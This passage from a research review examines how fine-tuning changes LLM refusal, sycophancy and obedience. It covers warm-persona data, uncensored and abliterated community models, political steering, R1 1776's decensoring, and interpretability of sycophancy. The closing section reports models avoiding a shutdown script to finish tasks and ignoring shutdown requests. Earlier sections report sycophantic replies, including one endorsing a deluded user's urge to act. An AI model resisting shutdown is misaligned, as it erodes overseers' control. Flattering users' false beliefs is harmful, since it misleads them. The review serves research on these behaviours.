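Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried to build that combination into the training data. In most warm conversations the user is pleasant and the assistant does as asked, so a model may learn warmth and compliance together. Cheung and Yang had GPT-4o rewrite the users' messages to be blunt and skeptical, and the assistant's replies to be warm, calm and firm.

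They then tested refusal, but not factual errors or agreement. The table shows how often each model's responses to 300 harmful instructions contained none of about 30 stock refusal phrases.

| Training data | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.0% | 95.7% | 40.3% | 60.7% |
| Warm replies | 51.7% | 56.3% | 49.0% | 36.0% |
| Disagreeable users, original replies | 18.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% | 32.3% |
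| Disagreeable users, warm but firm replies | 42.3% | 27.7% | 41.3% | 26.7% |

All four models refused 8 to 29 points more often after training on warm but firm replies than after training on ordinary warm ones. Cheung and Yang conclude that warmth doesn't have to make models less safe and that earlier losses in safety came from the data.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the Llama result is statistically significant. That model answered 95.7% of harmful instructions before the experiment's training, so it was probably the base model, and training had few refusals to remove. Cheung and Yang had also used this model and the same harmful-instruction benchmark to choose disagreeable users from ten personality types.

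The unmodified Qwen model's score also varied between experiments, from 40.3% in this one to 51.0% in a later one, a difference larger than most of the effects in the table. On a second set of harmful prompts, Qwen did slightly worse with the firm replies than with the ordinary warm ones.

It's also unclear whether the disagreeable users made the difference. GPT-4o was instructed to refuse harmful requests when needed and avoid sycophantic agreement when writing the firm replies, but not when writing the ordinary warm replies. The low rates in the third row might come from the disagreeable users or from leaving the assistant's replies unchanged. Training a model on the original conversations would settle this, but neither Cheung and Yang nor Ibrahim and colleagues did so.

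Measurements inside the models give little support to the explanation that warmth and compliance go together. If it were right, the internal directions for the two should be similar, but after ordinary warmth training they were nearly at right angles in all four models, with a similarity of 0.04 or less. In SmolLM3, warmth training lowered the similarity from 0.049 to 0.021 while the share of harmful instructions the model didn't refuse rose by 14 points, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

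Some of the new refusals are also odd. When asked about torture, the retrained model apologised and said it wasn't sure what the user meant. In a five-turn conversation about a security tool, it gave much the same description of the tool every time. Both responses count as safe, but neither is the warm, firm refusal that Cheung and Yang wanted.

Their comparison of existing datasets is more direct evidence that the choice of training data affects refusal. Training on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of emotional conversations, raised the share of harmful instructions that Mistral didn't refuse by 29 points, while training on ESConv, a collection of emotional support conversations, lowered it by 15. Both are standard sources of empathetic data, so empathy alone can't determine what happens to refusal. The evidence is more mixed for the loss of factual accuracy, which probably came partly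 from the choice of conversations and partly from the warm style.

### Do published models behave the same way?

None of these studies tested a published roleplay fine-tune. The researchers trained their own models or gave new prompts to existing ones. Zhao and colleagues' models are the closest to published ones, but each plays one character permanently, while published roleplay models usually have to play whichever character the user asks for. A model trained on hundreds of characters might show Freddy Krueger's habits only in his scenes, or its general behavior might shift slightly toward all the characters.

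Community makers are also less likely to leave refusal alone. A maker who wants dark fiction may start from an uncensored model, filter refusals out of the training dialogue or merge in a model that someone else has altered. Lower refusal in the published model would then be partly deliberate, so the laboratory results are probably a better guide to accidental changes in agreement than to the total loss of refusal.

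The laboratory tests are also much less demanding than real use. Zhao and colleagues tested no model larger than nine billion parameters, and most of the tests consist of a single message, while people may talk to a roleplay model for hours. Ibrahim and colleagues trained on general conversations rather than the intimate ones a companion app might use, so they expect their results to be conservative. But they acknowledge that messages combining personal disclosure, emotional cues and a factual question may be fairly rare in practice, so their tests may overstate the risk.

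A researcher could easily test the effect of roleplay training directly by asking a published roleplay fine-tune and its parent model to assess a plan to sell umbrellas bought for $12 at $9 each. Both models would answer first with no role, then as a doting friend, and then as a ruthless investor. If the fine-tune praises the plan more than its parent does only when playing the friend, the training has made it better at playing roles. If it also praises the plan more with no role, the training has made it more agreeable.

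## Can a model be trained to disagree, or to hold different opinions?

A model can be contrarian in its tone, in its willingness to contradict users, or in holding fixed opinions that its parent model didn't hold. An opinion here means a position that the model's answers consistently take. Given the umbrella plan, a model with a sour tone might call it pathetic but still write the brochure. A model that contradicts users would point out the $3 loss. A model with free-market opinions might criticize sales tax, no matter who asked.

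### Adding a negativity bias

The best-known attempts to change a model's tone come from a community maker who publishes as SicariusSicariiStuff. In January 2025 the maker released a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 intended to reduce what the community calls "positivity bias". The model's card, Hugging Face's *Negative_LLAMA_70B* (2025), gives examples from fiction. A character is tired and has sore legs after a long journey, and a character who is seriously annoyed by the user might hit the user. More than half of the training text came from books. The maker admits that the parent model is probably smarter.

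The maker's Assistant_Pepe series applied the idea to everyday assistance. According to Hugging Face's *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026), the aim was to maximise helpfulness and "shitposting" (deliberately crude online joking) while reducing positivity. The model is also meant to roast its users hard.

A harsh tone is no evidence of independent judgment. A model that mocks every business plan will be right about the bad ones, but it will also mock the good ones. Such a model can also be very obedient. *Assistant_Pepe_32B* (SicariusSicariiStuff, 2026) supplies a system prompt that tells the model its job is "to fulfill the will of thy user".

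The maker's best evidence that the 70-billion-parameter model thinks differently is that it solved two trick questions. One asks whether a man should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash his car. He should drive, since the car has to be there. The maker says Claude Sonnet 4.6 often insisted that this answer was wrong and argued with the user about it. If so, Claude was the more argumentative model, and it was mistaken. Two questions are also far too few to show anything about a model's judgment.

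It's also hard to say what caused the change in tone. The maker built the smallest version on a parent that was already abliterated (Featherless, *Assistant_Pepe_8B*, 2026). SicariusSicariiStuff reports in *Impish_LLAMA_4B Abliterated* that abliterating another model changed its writing style and measured political leaning. Comparing the small Pepe model with Meta's original would therefore mix the effects of abliteration and the negativity data.

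The only outside scores that the cards cite come from the UGI leaderboard, which covers things such as censorship, intelligence and political leaning. Nobody seems to have published an outside test of whether these models correct users who are wrong, or how often they attack users who are right. There is also no evidence that sour models make fewer mistakes, even though warm models make more.

### Agreeing only with people who like limes

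One small research team tried to train Qwen3-14B to agree with some users and oppose others. In each training example, the system prompt gave the model a taste in fruit, such as an unwavering preference for limes. The user then mentioned their own taste in fruit, stated a view on politics or on language-technology research, and asked whether the model agreed with a related claim. The sample answer sided with the user's view if the two tastes matched and opposed it if they clashed. The team used about 4,000 examples, half with matching tastes and half with clashing ones.

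The model learned the rule for fruit. The team then asked it philosophy questions and replaced the fruit with film genres, so that a model that loved horror films answered users who loved or hated them, with 100 questions for each case. The trained model's answers did not differ significantly from the original's, so the rule had not carried over.

A second version, trained on 25% agreeing and 75% disagreeing examples, did change. The table shows how often each model sided with the user on the philosophy questions.

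| Model | Same taste in films | Opposite taste |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.5% | 72.0% |
| Trained on mostly disagreeing examples | 69.0% | 67.0% |

This model was less agreeable than the original with both kinds of user, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 11.5 points to 2. With 100 questions per case, the 5-point drop for users with the opposite taste could easily be chance, but the 14.5-point drop for like-minded users probably isn't.

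The share of sample answers that disagree may explain why the two versions turned out differently. When 75% of them disagree, a model can match three-quarters of the answers by always disagreeing, whatever the fruit. When the examples are balanced, always disagreeing matches only half, so the model has to learn the rule. But it can learn a rule about fruit without learning one about shared tastes in general, and the fruit rule doesn't help when the user is talking about films.

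The team changed both the type of question and the type of preference, so we can't tell which change broke the behaviour. Suitable training examples were also hard to produce. The team had the original Qwen model write the sample answers, and 95.4% of its attempts to agree with users about politics were usable, compared with 39.0% of its attempts to disagree with them about language research. The topics differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests the model was much better at agreeing than at disagreeing.

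In a related experiment, the team trained the model to help users who shared its taste in fruit and to hedge with those who didn't. The behavior carried over weakly to party politics. When a system prompt said that the model supported the Democrats and the user was a Republican, the model replied that it didn't know the smallest prime number ending in 5. When the prompt only hinted that the user was a Republican, the hedging disappeared. The team judged the carryover by reading examples and did not count how often it happened.

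Even if the training had fully succeeded, the model would have learned to side with people based on their group rather than the merits of their views. Whether someone likes limes has no bearing on whether they are right about philosophy.

### Installing political opinions

Fixed opinions have been much easier to train into a model. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 chat models 11 political orientation tests. Most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. Rozado then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo with chosen political positions. These are designed experiments rather than community fine-tunes, since GPT-3.5 Turbo is not an open-weight model.

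| Version | Main published sources | Text snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, left-leaning authors | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, right-leaning authors | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | A think tank that promotes depolarisation, and a book by Steve McIntosh | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

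Each version also learned from answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written in the intended political style. On the tests, the left- and right-wing versions moved to their intended sides, and the third scored closer to the centre. Mowshowitz (2024), in *How Chatbots became Political*, puts the total cost of training the left- and right-wing models at about $2,000. The computing for an earlier RightWingGPT cost $300, according to the Manhattan Institute.

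Multiple-choice tests force a model to pick a side, which may make its opinions look firmer than they are. The follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), therefore asked models for policy recommendations in their own words. The left- and right-wing models' recommendations mostly matched their training. Open-weight models can be steered similarly. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political* (2024) describes a project that trained Llama and Mistral models on pairs of left- and right-leaning answers to the same question.

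These results don't show whether the models became less deferential. RightWingGPT would give a conservative and a socialist the same answer, which could look like flattery to the conservative and dissent to the socialist. Rozado asked each question without including a user's opinion, so the tests couldn't detect deference.

### Opinions spread to other topics

Newer models can pick up an opinion from much less data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on just 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers, or on the same questions with left-leaning ones. The answers were dry, defensible and confined to economics. The researchers then asked about unrelated topics, such as criminal justice and the environment, and had a language model place each reply on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each topic,

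shift = average score after training − average score before training

Across the unrelated topics, the right-leaning data moved the model by −0.186 and the left-leaning data by +0.168. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt moved it about as far on economics, but usually much less on other topics. About 50 examples of workplace advice that emphasised diversity moved the model left by 0.152, although their stated purpose was only to answer personnel questions.

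The effect was smaller (−0.04 and +0.09) in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3, the only open-weight model that Graham and colleagues tested. The study therefore doesn't show that a typical community fine-tune on economics would noticeably change a model's views on crime.

Part of the shift may also be word association rather than ideology. After training on right-leaning economics, GPT-4.1 chose starboard over port 58% of the time, up from 47%, even though that choice isn't political. But word association can't easily explain the changes on crime and the environment, which also appeared when models chose between two fixed answers without a judge.

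Tone had a separate effect. In another experiment, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 accurate answers about food safety, rewritten in the voice of a polished wellness magazine. The rewriting kept the facts but described food as "pure" or "compromised". After this training, the model's score for how firmly it pushed back when users described dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When a distressed user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected him firmly, while the retrained one said it was understandable that he wanted "to take decisive action".

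That is a change in agreement, though nobody had trained the model to agree. Its exact size is uncertain, because a judge may score a gentle correction as a weak one. The wellness model also moved by 0.27 on a separate credulity scale when asked control questions about harmless matters like jigsaw puzzles, so the judge was probably responding partly to style. But the 5G reply goes beyond a softer tone and endorses the user's wish to act on a false belief.

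### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

The most prominent attempt to change an open-weight model's opinions began with DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 avoids many questions that are politically sensitive in China. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government, so a search for refusal phrases would have missed almost all of the censorship.

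In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* describes the training data as about 40,000 prompts in several languages on some 300 censored topics. In its model card, *R1 1776*, Perplexity calls the model's answers unbiased and accurate. It used human annotators and language models to check for evasive or sanitised answers to more than 1,000 questions, and reports that the retraining did not harm the model's maths or reasoning.

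Outside tests found the retraining had worked less evenly than this suggests. In China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025), the free version of R1 1776 discussed most contentious topics with more nuance in English, but its answers in Chinese had hardly changed. Asked about Taiwan in Chinese, it still replied that the island "has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times". The test was informal, with no published count of questions.

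Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision it showed no political censorship. In a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight, refusals on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party came back. Perplexity's own paid service was running a compressed copy at the time.

This result is surprising because compression usually changes a model's behaviour very little. The retraining may have moved many weights by less than the rounding does. If retraining changes a weight from 0.500 to 0.503 and compression then rounds it to two decimal places, the weight returns to 0.50. This explanation is incomplete, because rounding also disturbs the weights that retraining moved further. Compression might also explain the unchanged Chinese answers, if the free version that China Media Project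 tested was compressed too.

Naseh and colleagues asked whether the new answers were accurate. They took 600 of their censored prompts and compared R1 1776's answers with the original R1's, which they obtained through a workaround. R1 1776 answered every prompt, but two OpenAI models acting as judges rated the original R1's answer more accurate in 58.2% and 62.5% of cases. The original's answers were closer to those of a third OpenAI model in 69.8% of cases.

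These figures are weak evidence about the truth, because the judges could be wrong about obscure Chinese history and all three models came from one company. The researchers' example is clearer. When asked about the dissident Qin Yongmin, R1 1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. He was not a student leader in the protests, and he signed the manifesto but did not co-write it.

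### Less deference, or a different master?

In its stock answers, R1 defers to its developer, which had to follow Chinese government rules. Perplexity replaced those answers with ones it considered unbiased. The resulting model, R1 1776, defers to its user more than R1 did, as other uncensored models do, but its positions on China still come from a company, Perplexity, that chose the training data.

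One of the two models may still be less biased than the other. Some training data is closer to the truth, and a model that can discuss what happened at Tiananmen is more useful than one that can't. But training a model on more accurate data doesn't make it think more independently, even though it gets more answers right.

Both errors about Qin overstated his prominence as an opponent of the Chinese government. One example can't establish a pattern, but it suggests a test. Researchers could give R1 1776 false claims that favour Beijing and equally false claims that favour its critics, with a user endorsing each one. A model that had become less deferential would reject both kinds, while one that had only changed sides would reject the first and accept the second. None of the outside tests described above did this.

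The history of R1 also suggests that a model's opinions can be changed but are not superficial. In tests, retraining removed most of R1's censorship in English, but some of it survived in Chinese and in compressed copies. These results fit the description in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) of R1's censorship as neither a detachable mask on a neutral core nor a fixed essence.

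### Disagreeing only when the user is wrong

Installing a new stance seems much easier than teaching a model when to disagree. A stance can be nearly the same for every user, so the training examples all push in one direction. Useful disagreement depends on the particular claim. A simple way to measure it is

discrimination = share of wrong claims the model disputes − share of right claims it disputes

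Suppose a parent model disputes 50% of its users' wrong claims and 5% of their right ones. Its discrimination is the difference between the two rates, 45 points. A disagreeable fine-tune that disputes 75% of the wrong claims and 30% of the right ones also scores 45. It catches more errors only because it objects to everything more often. A fine-tune that disputed 75% of the wrong claims and still only 5% of the right ones would score 70 and be a better critic.

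The evidence so far doesn't prove that this is harder to train, because the political fine-tunes and the lime experiment used different models, amounts of data and tests. The lime rule was also arbitrary, whereas a model often has some information about whether a user's claim is true. A rule that uses this information might carry over to new topics more easily than one about fruit. It still wouldn't let a model correct a user who says Sydney is the capital of Australia if the model had learned the same mistake.

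A fair test would train two copies of the same parent model on the same number of examples. One copy would learn a political stance. The other would learn to correct users who are wrong and agree with users who are right, with equal numbers of each, because too many wrong users could teach it to disagree with everyone. Both would then be tested on topics that were not in their training. If the first copy's stance spread to the new topics but the second copy was no better than the parent at telling right users from wrong ones, that would show that a stance generalizes more easily than the ability to judge when to disagree.

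## Do refusal, agreement and obedience move together?

Makers of community fine-tunes usually try to change one kind of deference and seldom check the others. Removing refusal may also make a model flatter its users, and training a model to criticize harshly may make it ignore instructions. The likelihood of these side effects depends on what causes the three kinds of deference.

One hypothesis is that refusal, agreement and obedience all depend on how eager the model is to please the user. An eager model praises the umbrella plan, writes the brochure without mentioning the $3 loss and rarely refuses, because refusing would disappoint the user. Making the model less eager should then reduce agreement and obedience and increase refusal.

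The rival hypothesis is that refusal, agreement and obedience are separate dispositions that training happens to change at the same time. A roleplay dataset might contain no refusals and many characters who act as doting friends, so a model trained on it would refuse less and agree more even if nothing inside the model connected the two.

Both hypotheses predict correlations across published models, so a correlation can't decide between them. Interventions are more useful. If eagerness is the only thing that changes, then in any given model

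change in refusal / change in agreement = a constant

whatever the intervention. An intervention that cuts agreement by 20 points and adds 10 points of refusal implies that another, cutting agreement by 40, should add about 20. (The rule breaks down near 0% and 100%, where a rate has no room to move.) If the dispositions are separate, the ratio can take any value and even change sign.

### Teaching sycophancy with the signal supplied

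In the most direct test, *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu controlled how sycophantic three Qwen3.5 base models became and then measured how often the models refused. The models had 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

The researchers first looked inside each model for a feature associated with sycophancy. Each model answered 1,400 requests twice, once when told to be sycophantic and once when told to be independent. The researchers then applied a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into tens of thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They chose the feature whose activity differed most between the two sets of answers.

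To check that the feature affected behaviour, they turned it up or down while the model was answering. In the smallest model, turning it up made 87.7% of the initially independent answers sycophantic, and turning it down made 57.4% of the initially sycophantic answers objective.

They then trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic examples mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca. They fine-tuned one copy normally. In other copies, they added the sycophancy feature to the model's activations or subtracted it throughout training, then stopped the intervention before testing. They tested the models on 400 prompts that invite sycophancy and 296 plainly harmful requests.

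In the largest model, the copy given ordinary fine-tuning replied sycophantically to 345 of the 400 prompts. The copy trained with the feature added did so for 131, or 62.0% fewer. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 2.1%, from 237 to 242, which could easily be chance. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 percentage points and refusal by 7.1 points. The middle model became much less sycophantic and refused slightly less.

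Subtracting the feature during training made all three models more sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning did. Refusal fell modestly in the smallest model, didn't change in the middle one and rose slightly in the largest, so sycophancy and refusal don't appear to change in a constant ratio.

The two measures overlapped a little, which should have made them move together more. Harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of request that the researchers used to choose the feature, and they made up 57 of the 400 sycophancy prompts.

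### Why adding the signal leaves less of the trait

Supplying a sycophancy signal during training can make a model less sycophantic afterwards, because training changes the weights only as much as it must to reproduce the examples. If an outside signal already pushes the model toward sycophantic answers, training changes the weights less, so less of the sycophancy remains when the signal is removed.

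Wang, Zou and Wu describe this with a simple equation. Suppose that the examples call for a sycophancy level of 10, that the model starts at 0, and that training closes 80% of whatever gap remains. Then

learned sycophancy = 0.8 × (10 − signal)

With no signal, the model learns 8. With a signal of 5, it learns only 4, although during training it behaves as if it had learned 9. With a signal of −5, the weights also have to offset the signal, so the model learns 12.

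The equation is an approximation, and very strong signals made the models repeat themselves or write unclear answers. The experiment also mostly limited how much new sycophancy the models picked up, rather than removing the sycophancy that a released chat model already has. The two may affect refusal differently.

### What the random directions rule out

Any large disturbance added to a model during training might change its behavior, so Wang, Zou and Wu repeated the training with three randomly chosen features for each model.

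At small doses, copies trained with the sycophancy feature subtracted were more sycophantic than copies trained with it added. The gap was 36.8 points in the smallest model, 6.5 in the middle one and 41.0 in the largest. For random features, the gap stayed within 6 points of zero in the two smaller models and ranged from −14.5 to 15.0 in the largest. The sycophancy feature therefore had an effect that random features did not, although the effect was small in the middle model. At stronger doses the difference between them was less clear, and in the largest model random features reduced sycophancy as much as the sycophancy feature did.

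Some of the random features raised refusal at least as much as the sycophancy feature did, so even the small gain in the largest model isn't evidence that a less sycophantic model refuses more.

### When the user pleads

A plain harmful request has little to do with the user's feelings, so eagerness to please may matter only when those feelings come up. Wang, Zou and Wu tested this by adding a short plea to each of the 296 requests. The pleas appealed to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and urged the model to comply. The table shows how often each model refused.

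| Model | Request | Base model | After ordinary sycophancy training | With the feature added in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Plain | 41.9% | 41.9% | 75.7% |
| 2B | With plea | 65.2% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| 9B | Plain | 87.2% | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| 9B | With plea | 90.9% | 65.5% | 80.1% |
| 35B | Plain | 88.9% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| 35B | With plea | 91.9% | 64.2% | 90.5% |

Sycophancy training weakened refusal under pressure in every model, and adding the feature during training restored much or all of it. In the largest model, refusal rose from 64.2% to 90.5%, a relative gain of 41.1% that made up about 95% of the loss. (This version received a stronger dose of the feature than the one whose sycophancy fell by 62.0%, so the two figures describe different models.)

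This is some evidence for a shared tendency to give way when a user pushes. But Wang, Zou and Wu report a comparison with random features for the plain requests but not for the pleas, so a general disturbance might also have produced the recovery, and they describe the revised training recipes as exploratory.

The pleas may not work quite as intended either. All three base models refused more often with a plea than without one, by 23 points in the smallest model. Every plea mentions refusing or turning the user away, which may simply have made the request look like one that assistants refuse.

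The smallest model also gives the clearest reason to doubt that a single trait drives both sycophancy and refusal. Its refusal of plain requests fell by 7.1 points at the lower dose but rose by almost 34 at the stronger one, even though both versions were much less sycophantic than the one with ordinary fine-tuning. The stronger dose may have disturbed something else that affects refusal, but that would still mean eagerness was not all that changed.

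### How closely are the two related in ordinary replies?

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored 8,830 replies from eight versions of Google's Gemini to prompts designed to draw out agreement. Whether a reply refused or complied explained 29% of the variation in sycophancy scores.

Even that modest figure is probably too high. The same judge model scored both properties, and its instructions were to give the lowest sycophancy score to replies that refused appropriately or stayed neutral, so some of the relationship was built into the scoring. In a quarter to a third of its votes, the judge labelled the prompt as asking for nothing harmful, and a refusal rate can't measure flattery in those cases. The models flattered most where they had least to refuse. On a scale from 1 to 5, demands for praise drew an average sycophancy score of 3.27, compared with 1.72 for unethical proposals.

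The relationship also looks uneven inside a model. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) traced both traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model. When they disabled the connections that feed the model's refusal direction, the model no longer leaned toward refusal. They then restored a single number for each token, its position along that direction, which recovered 94.2% of the lost tendency.

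Sycophancy was harder to trace to a single direction. Replacing the model's position along a sycophancy direction with its value from a non-sycophantic run explained less than a third of the difference in behaviour. Steering the model along that direction cut its average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100, but a direction that can change a behaviour isn't necessarily the one that normally produces it. This may be why the community has no popular edit for sycophancy, as it does for refusal.

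### Is agreement even one trait?

Agreement may not be a single trait that either moves with refusal or doesn't. Syco-bench found only weak correlations between its four tests, and suggests that the tests may measure fairly independent aspects of sycophancy or that some of them may not measure it well.

Noise could also contribute, since errors in two tests always shrink the correlation between them:

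observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If each test has a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.3. Syco-bench's weak correlations therefore can't rule out a moderate common factor.

Experiments on models' internal activations are more informative. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. They strengthened or weakened each direction and measured how often each of the three behaviours appeared. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering the direction for agreement with false claims changed that behaviour by 16.6 points on average and changed the other two by no more than about 1 point each. Praise was less separate in a small Llama model, where steering its direction changed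 praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

In the Qwen model's early layers, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.99. By layer 25, their similarity had fallen to 0.07. The early layers seem to encode that the model is going to agree, and only later layers encode whether the claim is true. A fine-tune that suppressed the early signal could make a model reject users' correct claims as well as their incorrect ones.

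Most of these tests used simple sums and facts, and the praise was for the user, as in "you are brilliant". Praise for a bad business plan is harder to separate from agreement, because calling the plan brilliant both flatters the user and endorses the plan. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise is about the quality of the user's work, and argues that such praise and subtler validation come from the same tendency to flatter.

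### Adopting an answer and abandoning one

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) showed in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* that agreement on facts can be divided further. They studied three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named a wrong answer. They then copied activations from the correct run into the wrong one, layer by layer, to see which layers restored the correct answer.

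In the Llama model, the user's opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, before the model started retrieving an answer at layer 17, and it biased the retrieval. A small set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, carried the opinion. Disabling a few of them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions with no stated opinion. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

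Chen and colleagues found that eight of the ten most important attention heads stayed the same when they changed how the user expressed the opinion. They tried open-ended questions, a rival answer in a second turn, and a description of the answer instead of the answer itself.

The exception was when the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer. Only four of the top ten heads were the same, and the correlation in head importance dropped to 0.27. Several of the new heads carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. This means that adopting a user's answer is partly a different process from abandoning the model's own.

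This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that post-training was the main reason models gave way to bare objections, but not the main reason they leaned toward claims in the prompt. A single sycophancy score averages the two behaviors, so it might show no change when a fine-tune weakens one and strengthens the other.

Some evidence does suggest that different forms of deference move together. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those more likely to give in to one user were also more likely to give in to a group. The correlation was about 0.56, but with only 15 models the true value could lie between about 0.06 and 0.83. A shared susceptibility to pressure would explain this, but so would uncertainty, because a model that is unsure of its answer will give it up whether one user or a group disagrees.

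*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) also used one method against both problems, training models to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains irrelevant pressure. In a small Gemma model, one version of the training raised the share of answers that resisted sycophancy from 48.9% to 64.0%. The paper reports the sycophancy and jailbreak results separately, so they show that the method helps with both problems but not that training against one reduces the other.

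### What the UGI Leaderboard measures

The UGI Leaderboard on Hugging Face is the community's own large comparison of models. UGI stands for "uncensored general intelligence", and models are ranked on both their knowledge of sensitive topics and their willingness to discuss them. Its creator, who posts as DontPlanToEnd, keeps the questions private so that model makers can't train on them. Because the leaderboard covers so many fine-tunes, it seems the obvious place to look for correlations between refusal and other behaviors.

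In the earlier version of the UGI leaderboard, the willingness and intelligence scores were correlated by construction. When Hampetiudo proposed combining the scores in *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10*, the creator explained that both were subsets of the same UGI questions. A model that refused to answer could therefore lose points on both. In *Intelligent vs Uncensored*, Animus777 asked whether a high rank meant that a model was clever or merely uncensored. The creator replied that nearly all the questions were about censorship, which made it hard to rank intelligence separately. The intelligence score averaged the questions that best tracked model size.

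The old willingness score was also very coarse. In *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, a commenter worked out from the spacing of the published scores that the score was based on only 11 questions. A model willing to answer 80% of such questions would get a perfect 10 about 9% of the time by luck. The creator agreed that the score needed more questions, and planned a separate set of questions for measuring intelligence that no model would have reason to refuse.

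The most useful of the planned changes was to measure willingness twice, once with no system prompt and once with a prompt telling the model to be uncensored. The difference would say something about obedience:

gain from the prompt = willingness with the prompt − willingness without it

Suppose two models score 4 without the system prompt, and with it one scores 9 while the other still scores 4. They refuse equally often by default, but only the first refuses less when the system prompt tells it to. The measure would be of little use for uncensored models, however, since a model that starts at 10 can't score any higher.

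Another community ranking, the *UGI Index*, treats willingness to answer and obedience as one trait. It combines the leaderboard's scores for uncensored knowledge, intelligence and writing, then multiplies the total by the willingness score to ensure that the top models are "OBEDIENT to the user". But a model that answers every forbidden question can still ignore other instructions.

None of these pages reports a correlation between willingness and any other score. Calculating one couldn't show whether refusal and agreement move together, because no score in the index measures how readily a model agrees with its user.

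### Corrections, system prompts and shutdown

The abliterated Qwen model in the Warsaw stock-market study suggests that models still follow formatting instructions fairly well after refusal is removed. Harder tests of obedience would check whether a modified model accepts a valid correction, follows the system prompt when the user contradicts it, and stops when told to. No published study appears to have run any of these tests on both a community fine-tune and its parent. Work on other models shows what such tests could reveal.

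Accepting a correction involves agreeing with the user. Suppose the umbrella seller explains that his $12 buys a box of two. Each umbrella then costs $6, and selling it for $9 earns $3. A model that still predicts a loss is failing to use the new information, not showing independence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing a user's influence on open-weight models can make them less reliable if it stops them from using new information from the user, although its steering experiments are preliminary.

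When the system prompt and the user give conflicting instructions, more obedience to one means less to the other. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trained two open-weight models on pairs of incompatible instructions. In one example, the system prompt tells the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user tells it to swap the capital and small letters in the system prompt. Models trained to side with the system prompt resisted conflicting instructions more often than the comparison models, by 18.0 points for a Qwen model and 10.5 for a Gemma model. A single obedience score would not show this shift from obeying the user to obeying the operator.

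An existing test, *IH-Benchmark* (2026), covers 32 models and measures which instructions they follow when the system prompt conflicts with the user, or the user conflicts with text returned by a tool. In the tool conflicts, the models followed the user 63.4% of the time on average, and 76.2% when the system prompt gave the strongest guidance on whether to trust the tool. The average didn't predict which models would benefit from the guidance, so a parent model's result would be a poor predictor of its fine-tune's.

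The evidence on shutdown covers only models as their developers released them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which some models avoided a shutdown script to finish their tasks. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced how often they did so to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Most results for the other twelve models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.

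*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work by AI agents. When seven models had a way to check that a request was genuine, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the kind of work. Without the check, Qwen 3.8 27B's noncompliance rate on one set of tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5%.

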